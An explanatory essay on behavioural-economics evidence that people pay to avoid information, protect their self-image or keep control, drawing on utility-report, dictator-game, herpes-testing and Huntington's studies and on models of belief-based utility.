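# What people pay to avoid information, protect their self-image and keep control: the economic evidence

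## What it means to pay for ignorance, self-image or control

Economists have usually treated information as a means to better decisions, and the authority to decide as a means to better outcomes. But over the past two decades, experiments in behavioural economics have found that some people give up money to stay ignorant of something, to keep thinking well of themselves, or to make a decision themselves even when someone else would have decided just as well. Although the sums are often only a few dollars, people do give up money, which they don't do when they voice an opinion in a survey.

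In 2015, Allcott and Kessler asked customers of Central Hudson, a gas and electricity utility in New York State, to choose between cheques with and without further Home Energy Reports (*The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, 2016). The utility had sent about 10,000 households up to four of these reports over the winter, and the survey went to the recipients. Each report is a one-page letter that compares a household's gas use with that of about 100 neighbours in similar homes and gives tips for saving energy. One question offered a $10 cheque with four more reports or a $9 cheque with none. A customer who chose the $9 cheque paid a dollar to avoid four letters about her own gas use. About 6 per cent of respondents preferred a $1 cheque without reports to a $10 cheque with them.

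Paying to stop the reports is odd, because anyone can throw a letter away. Customers may have reasons other than dreading the comparison with their neighbours. One respondent told the interviewers that the reports were a waste of paper, and another could not understand them. But part of the dislike does seem to come from the comparison. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a research network's summary of the published study, households whose survey form carried a reminder of the comparison valued the reports at $0.69 less on average, and heavier users of energy were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty. Still, most people welcomed the comparison, or at least did not mind it. When the interviewers asked by telephone about reports without it, 49 per cent said they would like them less and only 11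 per cent said more.

### What counts as avoiding information

People often fail to learn things, mostly for mundane reasons. *Information Avoidance*, a review of the field by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), therefore counts this as avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would turn it down even if access were free. She may already know roughly what the information contains. For example, someone who knows that her bank account is empty can still decline to open the bank's website.

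The second condition, that the information be free, excludes people who are only avoiding the cost of searching. A patient who skips an expensive test may dislike the expense, the result or both, and only the patient who would skip it at no charge is avoiding information. According to the review, people may also use the expense as an excuse, to themselves as much as to others. The condition also excludes much inattention. In models of rational inattention, a person with limited attention leaves some facts unread because she has better uses for her time. Reading them has an opportunity cost, so the information is not free. Golman and colleagues do count inattention as avoidance when people look away because the news would hurt.

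They also count strategic ignorance, which should be treated separately here because standard theory easily explains it. Their example is a union leader who chooses not to poll the members on management's first offer. As long as nobody knows how little the members would accept, she can bargain harder. Her ignorance helps her by changing what management does. An experiment on the taste for ignorance itself has to exclude any second party who would react to the participant's ignorance.

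Avoiding information to influence one's own behaviour is harder to classify. In a laboratory study by Huck, Szech and Wenner, described by Golman and colleagues, people did tedious tasks for either €1 or €0.10 each, and some could choose whether to learn the rate before starting. Of these, 31.6 per cent declined. Many said afterwards that a low rate would have discouraged them or a high one would have put them under pressure. Those who declined performed as well as people who knew they had the high rate and better than people who knew they had the low one. They avoided the information in order to work better, which they could have done even if they didn't find it unpleasant in itself.

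### Why free information should never be worth less than nothing

Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, describe the standard view that, in situations without an opponent, a person always likes having more information at least as much as having less. After learning the facts, she can still do whatever she would have done in ignorance, so she loses nothing if they give her no reason to change her plan and gains if they do. Economists call this gain, which comes only through better decisions, the instrumental value of information.

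Let c(a, s) be the cost of taking action a when the true state is s. Without information, the person picks one action for all states, so her lowest expected cost is the minimum over a of the expected value of c(a, s). With perfect information, she picks the best action in each state, so her expected cost is the expected value of the minimum over a of c(a, s). The instrumental value of the information is the first expected cost minus the second, which is never negative.

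Suppose a woman has a disease with probability 0.3. Treatment costs 20 and always works, and the untreated disease costs 100. Without a test, she takes the treatment, because it costs 20 whether or not she is ill, while doing nothing costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. With a perfect test, she takes the treatment only if she is ill, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the test is worth 20 − 6 = 14 to her.

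Now a clinic offers her the test free and she refuses. She has given up 14, so her dislike of knowing, measured in money, must be at least 14. If she pays 10 to avoid the test, she has given up 24, so the dislike must be at least 24. Both figures are lower bounds because she might have been willing to pay more.

The inference depends heavily on what she believes. In this example the test is worth most, 16, at a probability of 0.2, where treating and waiting look equally good to her. At a probability of 0.9 she would take the treatment almost regardless, and the test saves her only 2. If a researcher assumes 0.3 when the woman privately thinks 0.9, he will infer from her refusal a dislike of at least 14, when it shows only a dislike of at least 2. Where no treatment exists, the test has no instrumental value and she loses nothing by refusing it, so only paying to avoid it can show that she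 would rather not know. This is partly why experimenters often use information that can't improve any decision. They can then measure the dislike by the payment, without guessing what the information was worth to the person who refused it.

The standard account can't explain a dislike of 14 or 24 because it assumes that beliefs matter only through the choices they lead to. To account for this dislike, some economists have built models in which beliefs themselves cause satisfaction or distress.

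### Not knowing, thinking well of oneself, deciding for oneself

Some people in these experiments pay to avoid learning a fact about the world or their future. In Ganguly and Tasoff's *Fantasy and Dread*, for example, participants gave up $10 to avoid the result of a herpes test. Others pay to protect their self-image, which Bénabou and Henkel define as a set of beliefs about one's core traits, values, goals and social ties. Still others pay a control premium, which is the expected payoff they give up to make a decision or determine their payoff themselves.

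Avoiding information and protecting one's self-image can overlap. In *Selective Memory around Big Life Decisions*, Müller (2022) offered people in a panel of 3,936 Kenyans money for remembering how many children they had wanted when they were younger, and for accepting reminders of that number. By their thirties, 29 per cent had more children than they had once wanted. These respondents in particular misremembered their old wishes as closer to the family they now had, and they did not want to be reminded, even for money. They seem to have avoided the information to keep a settled view of their own lives.

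People can also avoid information for reasons other than protecting their self-image. Someone who puts off looking up the result of a lottery draw is holding on to the hope of winning, and Bénabou and Henkel don't count beliefs about lotteries and investments as part of self-image. Concern for self-image can also make people buy information. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Eil and Rao in which participants who had received good news about their standing on an intelligence test were willing to pay to learn their exact rank.

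Wanting to protect one's self-image can conflict with wanting to make the decision oneself, and the clearest case comes from the dictator game. In its basic form, one participant, the dictator, divides a sum of money between herself and another participant, usually a stranger, who has no say in the division.

Dana, Cain and Dawes let dictators choose how to divide $10, then offered them $9 to leave the game, in which case the recipient would never learn that there had been one. Bénabou and Henkel report that about 28 per cent took the $9. A purely selfish dictator would have kept all $10, and a generous one would have used the $10 to give something away, so those who left paid a dollar to avoid the decision. On the standard view, a right to decide, like a piece of information, never has negative value, because one can always pick what the default would have been. Their behaviour is therefore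 as puzzling as refusing a free test. It is also the opposite of paying a control premium. Bénabou and Henkel caution that, because the recipient would not find out, some of those who left may have cared more about the recipient's opinion of them than about their opinion of themselves.

People can also want control without wanting information. In a dictator game, the dictator may insist on making the division but decline to find out how it affects the recipient.

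### Putting a number on it

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something, or to avoid it. People asked for this amount directly may give careless or flattering answers, so experimenters attach real consequences to the answers. Allcott and Kessler used a seven-row price list, in which each row is a choice between two packages and the sums change from row to row.

| Cheque that comes with four more reports | Cheque that comes alone | Value of the reports to someone who takes the cheque alone |
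|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | −$9 or less |
| $10 | $5 | −$5 or less |
| $10 | $9 | −$1 or less |
| $10 | $10 | $0 or less |
| $9 | $10 | $1 or less |
| $5 | $10 | $5 or less |
| $1 | $10 | $9 or less |

A household that keeps the reports in the fourth row and gives them up in the fifth values them at between zero and one dollar. After the survey, a lottery picked one row for each household, which received whatever it had chosen in that row, so a false answer could only get it a package it liked less. The first row had a 98.6 per cent chance of being picked, because the utility had to keep sending most of the reports to satisfy its regulator. In theory, honest answers are still in a household's interest in every row, as long as each row has some chance of being picked. The answers do look considered, since the average value was almost identical by post and by telephone among 224 households that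 gave usable answers both ways.

A price list gives only a range for the most a person would pay. To get a single figure, economists use a random-price mechanism, usually the one that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. The participant states the most she would pay, and a price is drawn at random. If her figure is at least as high as the price, she buys at that price. Otherwise she pays nothing and gets nothing. Her figure determines whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she gains nothing by misstating it. In *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues (2021) report trying this in rural Uganda with a voucher that participants could exchange on the spot for 1,400 shillings. A participant who bid 1,000 would miss a gain of 200 if the price drawn was 1,200, and one who bid 1,800 would lose 200 if it was 1,600. About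 86 per cent of the 200 participants made the best possible bid, with little difference between those who stated a figure and those who worked through a price list.

That suggests people understand the procedure, but a voucher has its value printed on it, and nobody has a ready figure for what avoiding a diagnosis is worth to them. People who have to come up with one on the spot may be influenced by the procedure. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* cites growing evidence that stated values shift with the distribution of the random prices, which in theory should make no difference. In one such experiment, by Mazar and colleagues, people stated higher values when high prices were more likely. A comparison between two groups who went through the same procedure is therefore probably more reliable than the dollar figure for either group.

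The simplest method is to attach a small payment to one of two options and count how many people choose it. Serra-Garcia and Szech, whose study Bénabou and Henkel summarise, gave participants an envelope that was equally likely to hold a $10 donation to charity or nothing. Participants decided whether to look inside, then chose between donating the contents and taking about $2.50 for themselves. When opening the envelope and leaving it shut were both free, slightly under half left it shut. About 30 per cent left it shut when doing so cost 10 cents, and about 70 per cent did when opening it cost 10 cents. Since 10 cents shifts the share of avoiders by some 20 percentage points in either direction, many of those who avoid free information evidently care very little either way, while a sizeable minority will pay at least 10 cents to avoid it.

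The share of people who pay and the average amount they would pay can give quite different impressions. Allcott and Kessler put the average value of a year's energy reports at just under $3, so the utility could fairly claim that its customers liked them. Yet 34 per cent valued the reports at zero or less, and the average was positive because many others valued them highly, including 20 per cent who put them at $9 or more. The 34 per cent also includes people who would turn the reports down as a gift but would not pay to avoid them. The paper's distribution implies that about 11 per cent would have given up $5 or more to avoid them. The average is also partly guesswork, because the list of amounts stops at $9 and cannot show how far beyond that anyone would go. Allcott and Kessler assume a value of −$12.31 for people off the bottom of the list and $14.45 for people off the top.

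Even the share depends on how much trouble it is to refuse. Any household could stop the reports by contacting the utility, and by September 2015 only sixteen of the roughly 10,000 had done so. (Only about a quarter of the households answered the survey, and those who did may have differed from the rest.)

The amount forgone is another measure, and often the one that matters most to the person. The woman in the earlier example who refuses the free test forgoes 14, though a count of payments would record zero. If she pays 10 to avoid the test, she forgoes 24 in total. The payment and the amount forgone are equal when the information is useless, and nearly equal in many laboratory experiments. With a real medical test, the forgone benefit does not appear in any price list and may be far larger than any fee.

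## How a belief can be worth money

The woman who refuses a free medical test gains in belief-based utility, the economists' term for satisfaction or distress that comes directly from what one believes. In the simplest model, p is the probability a person assigns to having some good trait, such as high intelligence or a healthy gene, and V(p) is how much holding that belief is worth to her in money. Suppose that nothing she could learn would change any decision, so that information has no instrumental value.

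If she stays ignorant, she keeps V(p). If she learns the truth, she gets V(1) with probability p and V(0) with probability 1 − p, so knowing is worth pV(1) + (1 − p)V(0) on average. On a graph against p, that average is a straight line from V(0) to V(1). She will pay to avoid the truth wherever V lies above the line and to learn it wherever V lies below. The most she would pay is the gap between V and the line.

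| V(p) | Her belief p | Value of not knowing | Value of knowing | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10√p | 0.5 | 7.07 | 5.00 | 2.07 not to know |
| 10p² | 0.5 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 to know |
| 10p + sin(2πp) | 0.25 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 not to know |
| 10p + sin(2πp) | 0.75 | 6.50 | 7.50 | 1.00 to know |

All three curves rise from 0 to 10, so she always prefers to be surer that she has the trait. They differ only in how much she values the uncertain beliefs in between.

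With V = 10√p, going from no hope to an even chance adds 7.07, and going from there to certainty adds only 2.93, so at an even chance bad news would lower V more than good news would raise it. A curve that bends downwards like this (a concave curve) lies above the straight line between its endpoints, so she would refuse any information that couldn't change her choice, whatever she expected it to show. In their 2017 review, Golman and colleagues object that concavity predicts far more avoidance than researchers observe. Participants in an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, for example, paid to learn a fact even though the same choice was best either way. With V = 10p², which bends upwards (a convex curve), most of the value comes from getting close to certainty, and she would pay to find out at any p between 0 and 1.

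The third curve is concave for low beliefs and convex for high ones, so the same person avoids the truth when she expects bad news and seeks it when she expects good news. People often do behave this way, which is a problem for theories of belief-based utility. Eliaz and Spiegler argued in 2006 that many of these theories imply that someone who avoids information when she fears the worst must also avoid it when she expects the best. The third curve does not have this problem for a perfect test, but it makes an odd prediction about imperfect ones. At p = 0.75 she would pay 1 for a perfect test but 1.33 for a flawed one that fails everybody without the trait and, by mistake, one in nine of those with it. She has a two in three chance of passing, which would make her certain she has the trait. If she fails, her belief drops only to 0.25, where she still has some hope and would rather not learn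 more. If people who expect good news prefer the more accurate of any two tests, V must be convex from 0 to 1, and they should also prefer the more accurate test when they expect bad news.

### Anticipation and ego

Feelings about the future can shape V. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the standard theory of choice under uncertainty to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know it. The pleasure of looking forward to an outcome, or the distress of dreading it, is called anticipatory utility. In this model, a patient may avoid a diagnosis because a positive result would leave her worrying for years about the course of the disease, even though avoiding the diagnosis does nothing to prevent the disease.

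Caplin and Leahy also show that such feelings can make people's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a man stays calm all year because he intends to have an operation in December. By December he has already had the benefit of the calm, so it no longer offsets his fear of the operation, and he may cancel.

Anticipation can't be the only reason people value beliefs, because Bénabou and Henkel observe that even people who are about to die care a lot about their self-image. *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (Köszegi, 2006) models a decision maker who directly values thinking well of herself. She chooses between a safe option and an ambitious one, such as working in a record shop or opening her own, and gets "ego utility" from believing that she is good enough for the ambitious one. Suppose V is 10 when she puts the probability that she is good enough above 0.5, and zero otherwise.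 At 0.6 she has 10 as long as she learns nothing more, while learning the truth would give her 6 on average, so she would pay 4 not to know. At 0.4 she has zero, and learning the truth would give her 4 on average, so she would pay 4 to find out.

This makes people overconfident as a group, even though nobody reasons badly. Suppose 36 of 90 people have the ability, and each person starts by correctly putting her own chance of having it at 0.4. Each then looks for evidence about herself. The first piece is encouraging for all 36 and, misleadingly, for 24 of the other 54. These 60 people now put their chance at 36 in 60, or 0.6, and stop looking. The remaining 30 know they lack the ability. Two thirds of the group now reasonably believe that they probably have the ability, although only 40 per cent do.

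They may not act on that belief. If the ambitious option would reveal her ability, a fairly confident person may stay in the record shop for fear of what she would learn. In Köszegi's model, the probability of choosing the ambitious option falls towards zero as ego becomes more important. Someone who has already tried it and done badly may instead carry on at a loss, hoping that a success will restore her opinion of herself. Köszegi applies the model to small investors. Picking shares tests their skill, so some people who think they would be good at it stay out of the market. People already in the market learn little more about their skill from trading a lot than from trading a little, so they act on their overconfidence and trade too much.

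Köszegi predicts that people with a low opinion of themselves will keep asking for information and that contented people will stop. But *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies that found the reverse. People would pay more for an assessment of their intelligence or looks the better they expected it to be.

### Believing better than the odds

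So far p has been an honest estimate. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory of optimal expectations, which the 2017 review describes, people can choose to be more hopeful than the evidence justifies, because hope feels good now. Ignorance can then be valuable even if V is a straight line. With V = 10p, a person with an honest estimate of 0.5 gets 5 on average whether or not she learns the truth. If she believes 0.7 instead, she gets 7 until she learns the truth, and then 5 on average. But she risks a worse disappointment later, and in the meantime she makes decisions based on an overestimate of her chances.

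Some people seem to act on such hopes. Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disorder, and a genetic test can show who will develop it. According to the review, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that people at risk who had not taken the test made much the same life decisions as people who had tested negative. If the untested people had weighed their risk properly, their decisions should have fallen between those of people who tested negative and people who tested positive.

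Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, derives a similar pattern from a different model, in which people pursue whatever they expect to turn out better than their current estimate of it. They avoid information when their estimate is too high, because it will probably disappoint them, and seek it when their estimate is too low. Someone who is too pessimistic about a mediocre record should therefore want to look at it, and someone who is too optimistic about an excellent record should not. The result requires holding the estimate fixed while the person chooses, and it is hard to see how someone could respond to an error in their own estimate without correcting it.

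### Confidence, effort and self-signalling

Beliefs can also be valuable when they bring no pleasure. Bénabou and Tirole, whose work Bénabou and Henkel summarise, treat self-confidence as a remedy for weak willpower. Suppose a project takes effort that a student values at −4 and brings a reward worth 10 if it succeeds. In advance, she wants to do it if her chance of success is above 0.4. But when it is time to work, the future reward looks a third smaller to her, and she works only if her chance is at least 0.6. Her chance is 0.9 if she has high ability and 0.5 if she has low ability, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If she doesn't know her ability, she puts her chance at 0.7 and does the work, for an expected gain of 7 − 4 = 3. If she knew, she would work only with high ability, and her expected gain would be half of 5, or 2.5. Not knowing is worth 0.5 to her because she then does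 the work even if her ability is low.

A less confident student, who gives herself one chance in eight of having high ability, puts her chance of success at 0.55 and doesn't start. She gains by finding out her ability, since she might learn that the work is worth doing. So this model, like Köszegi's, predicts that confident people are the ones who avoid information, and the same studies count against that prediction. Bénabou and Henkel mention that confidence is also useful because people who believe in their own qualities find it easier to convince others of them.

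People self-signal when they act to give themselves evidence that they are a certain kind of person, and this depends on forgetting. If a man remembers exactly why he gave to charity, he learns nothing more about his character from the gift. If he will later remember the gift better than the motive, he has a reason to give more than he otherwise would. Selfish people may then imitate generous ones, and generous people may give still more to set themselves apart.

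Even considering a question can be evidence of what kind of person you are. Someone may refuse to think about what she would accept for betraying a friend, because working it out could make her think less of herself. Bénabou and Henkel call this refusal a mental taboo.

They also argue that a belief about oneself becomes more valuable the more one has invested in things that go with it. Faith in an afterlife is more reassuring to a person who has kept the commandments for forty years, and the stronger her faith, the more reason she has to go on keeping them. The belief and the investment can increase each other and leave a person worse off than when he started, as may happen to a workaholic who comes to see himself as nothing but his job.

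### Attention and curiosity

Unlike the explanations above, Golman and Loewenstein's model explains why people want to know the answer to a riddle. In their model, beliefs affect utility in proportion to the attention they get. A question gets more attention if it is important (one's utility depends heavily on the answer) or salient (circumstances bring it to mind). Surprising news also increases attention, and news is more surprising the further it moves a belief.

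The demand for a piece of information is then the sum of its instrumental value, curiosity and motivated attention. Curiosity is the gain from settling the question with attention held fixed. It is never negative, because open questions in this model are unpleasant in proportion to the attention they get. Motivated attention is the effect of the extra attention that news brings to a belief. It is positive if the belief is pleasant to think about and negative if it is unpleasant.

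Suppose an employee has an unread appraisal. She knows it is poor, and the result is equally likely to feel like −4 or −6, an average of −5. Before reading it, she gives the matter one unit of attention, and the uncertainty lowers her well-being by another 1, to −6. Reading it ends the uncertainty but raises her attention by half, which puts her at 1.5 × −5 = −7.5 on average. She is 1.5 worse off, because ending the uncertainty adds 1 (curiosity) and the extra attention subtracts 2.5 (motivated attention). If the possible results had felt like +4 and +6, reading would have taken her from 4 to 7.5 on average. She can avoid bad news and seek good news even if V is a straight line, because knowing something affects her more than suspecting it.

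Golman and colleagues tested the model in five online experiments with 2,361 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They measured demand in effort rather than money, partly because in everyday life people spend effort on information more often than they spend money on it.

In the first two experiments, participants could earn $2 by solving three picture puzzles, the last of which was hard. Those who failed the last puzzle learned that they had lost the bonus. They could then see the solution by clicking a button repeatedly, without knowing how many clicks it would take. The solution was neither good nor bad news, and seeing it could not win back the $2. They clicked 5.68 times on average when the first two puzzles were easy, so that the last one had usually lost them the bonus, and 4.34 times when all three were hard. In a smaller experiment, people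 clicked 4.27 times if they were offered the solution immediately and 3.23 times if they were offered it a day later.

The other three experiments tested how well participants recognised emotions in 40 photographs of faces. To see their exact score, participants had to do a dull three-minute task without pay. When the bonus for getting half the photographs right was $1, 42.3 per cent completed the task, compared with 30.9 per cent when it was 5 cents, although everyone would find out whether they had won the bonus anyway. The next experiment had no bonus, and participants received the invitation to do the task by email, either within 15 minutes of the test or 24 hours after it. Of those who got it early, 45.7 per cent started the task, against 37.2 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.104). The difference was clearer when counting only responses within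 an hour (29.7 against 19.1 per cent), but that comparison is weaker evidence because it depends on the choice of cut-off, although other cut-offs gave similar results.

The last experiment varied how good the news was likely to be. Participants took an easy or a hard version of the test and then saw two scores, one of which was theirs. To find out which, they had to do a dull task, guessing the ages of 15 more people. When both scores were above average, 60.4 per cent did the task. When both were below average, 38.7 per cent did. The difference fits the model, and some people seem to be curious even when they expect bad news. But most of the people who faced only bad news had just struggled through the hard test, so some may have skipped the task because they were tired of looking at faces.

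None of the five experiments let people pay to avoid information. The results support the model's account of what raises and lowers demand for information, but they can't show that demand ever falls below zero.

The model also implies that the amount people will pay to avoid information can be a poor guide to their later happiness. The surprise of bad news wears off, and people give a question less attention once it is settled. In a study described in the 2017 review, Smith and colleagues followed patients who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, operations that divert the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Patients whose operation was permanent grew happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population. Those whose operation might later be reversed became steadily unhappier. These patients had not chosen their uncertainty, but a person who pays to avoid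 a diagnosis may be paying to stay in a similar state.

### How far people can deceive themselves

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, limits a person's ability to give herself a hopeful belief, even if that belief is worth money. If she follows the rule, then before she looks at any evidence she must expect her belief afterwards to equal, on average, her belief now. If she expected it to be higher on average, she would already have reason to raise it.

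Selective memory cannot raise the average belief above the true share as long as people know their own habits. Suppose that 50 of 100 people have some ability and that 60 of the 100, half of them able, take a perfect test. The 30 who pass remember it. Of the 30 who fail, 20 forget that they ever took it. These 20 and the 40 who took no test remember no result, and only 20 of these 60 people have the ability. Someone who remembers no result, but knows that people forget their failures, will therefore put her chance of having the ability at one third. Across all 100 people, the average belief is (30 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 60 × ⅓) / 100 = 0.5, which is the true share. The people who forgot a failure think better of themselves as a result, but the 40 who never took the test think worse of themselves, because they must now suspect that they failed it.

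Forgetting has made their beliefs less informative without making them more favourable on average. They might still want to forget, depending on V. With V = 10√p, forgetting raises the value of the average person's beliefs from 5.83 to 6.46, but with V = 10p² it lowers the value from 4.00 to 3.67. People can also change how beliefs are spread around the average, as in the record-shop example, where 60 people were mildly hopeful, 30 had no hope, and the average stayed at 0.4.

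The average belief rises only if people are at least partly naive. If the 60 with nothing in mind treat the blank as uninformative and say 0.5, the average belief rises to 0.6, although only half of them have the ability. Bénabou and Henkel describe a similar naivety in people who avoid information and then conclude nothing from having avoided it. For example, someone who chooses not to find out whether her choice hurts a stranger ought to take that as a bad sign about her own kindness. Bénabou and Henkel think the evidence favours at least partial naivety, since people who remember selectively end up with inflated opinions of their ability.

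### Could V explain anything at all?

If V can be drawn freely, the theory is almost impossible to prove wrong with complete tests. Whichever of these tests a person accepts or refuses, one can draw a curve that lies above the line wherever she refuses and below it wherever she accepts. Caplin seems to have taken this problem seriously. In the slides for a lecture he gave a decade after the 2001 paper, Caplin (2011), *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, he wrote that he had become "obsessed with testability" along the way.

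Partial tests provide more ways to disprove the theory. Suppose an experimenter finds that a woman would pay 1 to avoid a complete test at p = 0.25, nothing either way at 0.5, and 1 to take it at 0.75, as with the third curve. He then offers her, at 0.5, a partial test that will move her to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. The three prices imply that she should be indifferent to it, because its effects at 0.25 and 0.75 cancel. If she pays to avoid it, no V that depends on p alone can describe her preferences. If V depends on p alone, a day's delay also cannot change demand when the odds stay the same, but the puzzle experiment found that it did.

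Each of the particular models is also more restrictive than V in general.

| Source of the belief's value | What would count against it as the explanation |
|---|---|
| Anticipation | People avoid the information just as much when no outcome they care about lies ahead |
| Ego utility with a bar to clear | People who think poorly of themselves avoid information, and contented people seek it |
| Optimal expectations | People who refuse the test have accurate beliefs and plan accordingly |
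| Confidence as a spur to effort | People avoid the information just as much when there is no work left to do |
| Self-signalling | People behave the same way when the choice reveals nothing about them |
| Attention | Reminders and delays make no difference, or people avoid pleasant news more than unpleasant news |

The findings on who pays for feedback count against two general explanations of who avoids information, Köszegi's form of ego utility and the idea that people value confidence because it motivates effort. But one person can have several of these motives at once. A man may look up his test score because he expects it to be good and still turn down a promotion because he is afraid of what it would show about him.

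## Paying not to know what the future holds

People who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and suffer from dreading bad ones should be more eager to learn about the future when they expect it to be pleasant. Ganguly and Tasoff tested this in *Fantasy and Dread* with a lottery, two herpes tests and an imaginary disease. For the first two experiments, they recruited 194 sexually active young adults, mostly students, in Claremont, California.

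### Opening an envelope early

Each participant sat in front of two sealed envelopes. One had a 1 in 10 chance of containing $10 and the other a 1 in 10 chance of containing $100. Participants would open both at the end of the session, 20 to 40 minutes later, and knowing the contents sooner could not help them. Yet 43 per cent gave up 50 cents to open the $100 envelope at once, and 17.5 per cent did so for the $10 envelope. Some gave up 50 cents to wait instead: 25 per cent of participants for the $100 envelope and 36 per cent for the $10 envelope.

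The larger prize made more people want to know early, as Ganguly and Tasoff had predicted. But the larger prize also made the question more important, and in Golman and Loewenstein's model people are more curious about important questions whether or not they expect a pleasant answer. The lottery results fit both explanations.

The result was also weaker when Ganguly and Tasoff repeated the experiment with 99 other people. They taped real banknotes to the desks and had participants roll dice inside closed boxes, so that nobody could suspect a computer of cheating. Only 13 per cent paid to learn early about the $100, the same share as for the $10. The share who paid either to hurry the news or to delay it fell from 83 per cent in the first experiment to 34 per cent, even though giving up as little as 5 cents counted as paying. More people paid to delay the news about the $100 than the news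 about the $10, the reverse of the original order, though that difference could be due to chance. When participants had to choose which result to learn first, 18 per cent gave up money to learn about the $100 and 10 per cent to learn about the $10, which is consistent with the original finding.

Ganguly and Tasoff suspect that people felt foolish buying useless information with an experimenter standing nearby. If so, the desire for such information, which most of the first group showed in private, was weak enough that mild embarrassment suppressed it in many of the second group.

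### Refusing a herpes test

In the second experiment, the same 194 people read about the two types of herpes virus. Type 1 usually causes cold sores and type 2 usually causes genital herpes, which 93 per cent of participants thought was worse. Neither has a cure, but drugs can shorten outbreaks and make a carrier less likely to infect a partner, so a test result is useful.

Accounts of the study differ on why participants were offered $10. According to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014), the researchers offered it for being tested, while CMC Magazine's *Is ignorance really bliss?* describes it as a payment for taking part. The experiment's instructions show that, for each type, participants chose between $11 with the test and $1 without it. Those who refused therefore gave up $10 they would otherwise have received,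 but handed over no money. They kept a separate $10 for turning up.

Fear of needles can't explain the refusals, because anyone selected for a blood draw had to give blood whatever she had chosen, and the researchers would throw the sample away if she had refused the test. They planned to draw blood from only about one participant in ten and to carry out only one of her six answers, so a refusal cost about 17 cents on average. Participants were told to answer as if they would be selected, but they had less reason to think hard than if $10 had depended on every answer.

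Another pair of questions reversed the sums, so participants could give up $10 to be tested. The table shows the results for all 194 people, along with the lottery results.

| Information | Amount at stake | Gave it up to know | Gave it up not to know, or to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the $10 envelope | $0.50 | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| Contents of the $100 envelope | $0.50 | 42.8% | 24.7% |
| Herpes type 1 | $10 | 22.7% | 6.7% |
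| Herpes type 2 | $10 | 25.3% | 11.9% |

The refusal rates usually quoted are different. The review by Golman and colleagues gives 5 per cent for type 1 and 16 per cent for type 2, the source of the claim that people were three times as likely to refuse the type 2 test. These figures seem to cover only the 96 people who did the herpes part before the lottery. In the full sample, 13 people refused the type 1 test and 23 refused the type 2 test, a ratio of less than two. For each type, at least twice as many people gave up $10 to be tested as gave it up to avoid the test.

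The prospect of a more serious disease seems to make some people avoid testing and others want to be tested. Participants also had to say which test they would take if they could have only one. Of the 21 people who had paid only to avoid tests, 62 per cent gave up another $10 to take the type 1 test instead of the test for type 2, the more serious disease. Of the 54 who had paid only to be tested, 35 per cent gave up another $10 to take the type 2 test, and 7 per cent to take the type 1 test.

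### Was it dread?

A person might refuse a herpes test for fear of gossip, insurers or a faulty result. Ganguly and Tasoff promised participants that an independent laboratory would send the results confidentially, and that neither the researchers nor the participants' doctors would see them. In case participants did not believe this, the researchers also asked them in a final questionnaire whether they would like to know if they had herpes, and why.

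Of the 25 people who had refused a test and answered this question, 15 said they would like to know. Perhaps they wanted to hear it from their own doctor, or at another time, or thought that a responsible person ought to say yes. Some may have misread the earlier choices. The other ten said they would rather not know, and they could tick more than one reason. Nine expected a positive result to cause unnecessary stress or anxiety. Five worried that other people would find out, and three that insurers would. Four did not want to feel responsible for infecting others. The list did not mention distrust of the test, but nobody ticked "other", which is some evidence that distrust was not a reason.

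Stigma is harder to rule out. Participants who said that a partner's herpes would put them off were no more likely to refuse the tests, but with so few refusals, the experiment could have detected only a very strong relationship. The clearest cases of dread are therefore nine people out of 194. They show that some people will give up $10 to avoid a frightening result, but nine cases are too few to estimate how common such people are.

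### An imaginary disease

Ganguly and Tasoff removed most of these other reasons in their third experiment, though only by making the situation hypothetical. They asked 236 Americans online to imagine that a cousin had contracted "Gangoff disease", which has a mild and a severe form. In one version, the mild form blurs vision and the severe form causes blindness. In the scenario, respondents had a 2 per cent chance of getting each form, in either 11 or 29 years, and nothing could prevent it. The hospital already had their blood, the tests were perfectly accurate, and nobody else could learn the results.

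About 58 per cent would take each test at once, and another quarter or so would put it off. The share who would never be tested was 16 per cent for the mild form and 15 per cent for the severe one. On average, severity made almost no difference to people's choices, but a minority behaved as the theory of dread predicts. If the law forced people to take one test immediately, 22.5 per cent would choose the test for the mild form, and this group also tended to put off both tests for longer.

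The best predictor of delay was whether someone agreed that she would put the disease out of her mind if untested. This fits Golman and Loewenstein's model of attention, because a person who will worry anyway has less to gain from not knowing. People who found the disease more frightening were not reliably more likely to delay.

In his interview with CMC Magazine, Ganguly suggested that health campaigns may discourage testing when they stress how grim an incurable disease is. The herpes results give some support to this, but the results for the imaginary disease give very little.

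### Living at risk of Huntington's disease

Anyone who has a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene that causes it. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about twenty years later. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, analysed data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. Over ten years about 7 per cent took it, and about 5 per cent did so before they had any symptoms. Laboratories charge $200 to $300 for the test, and the consultations that most centres require may double the bill.

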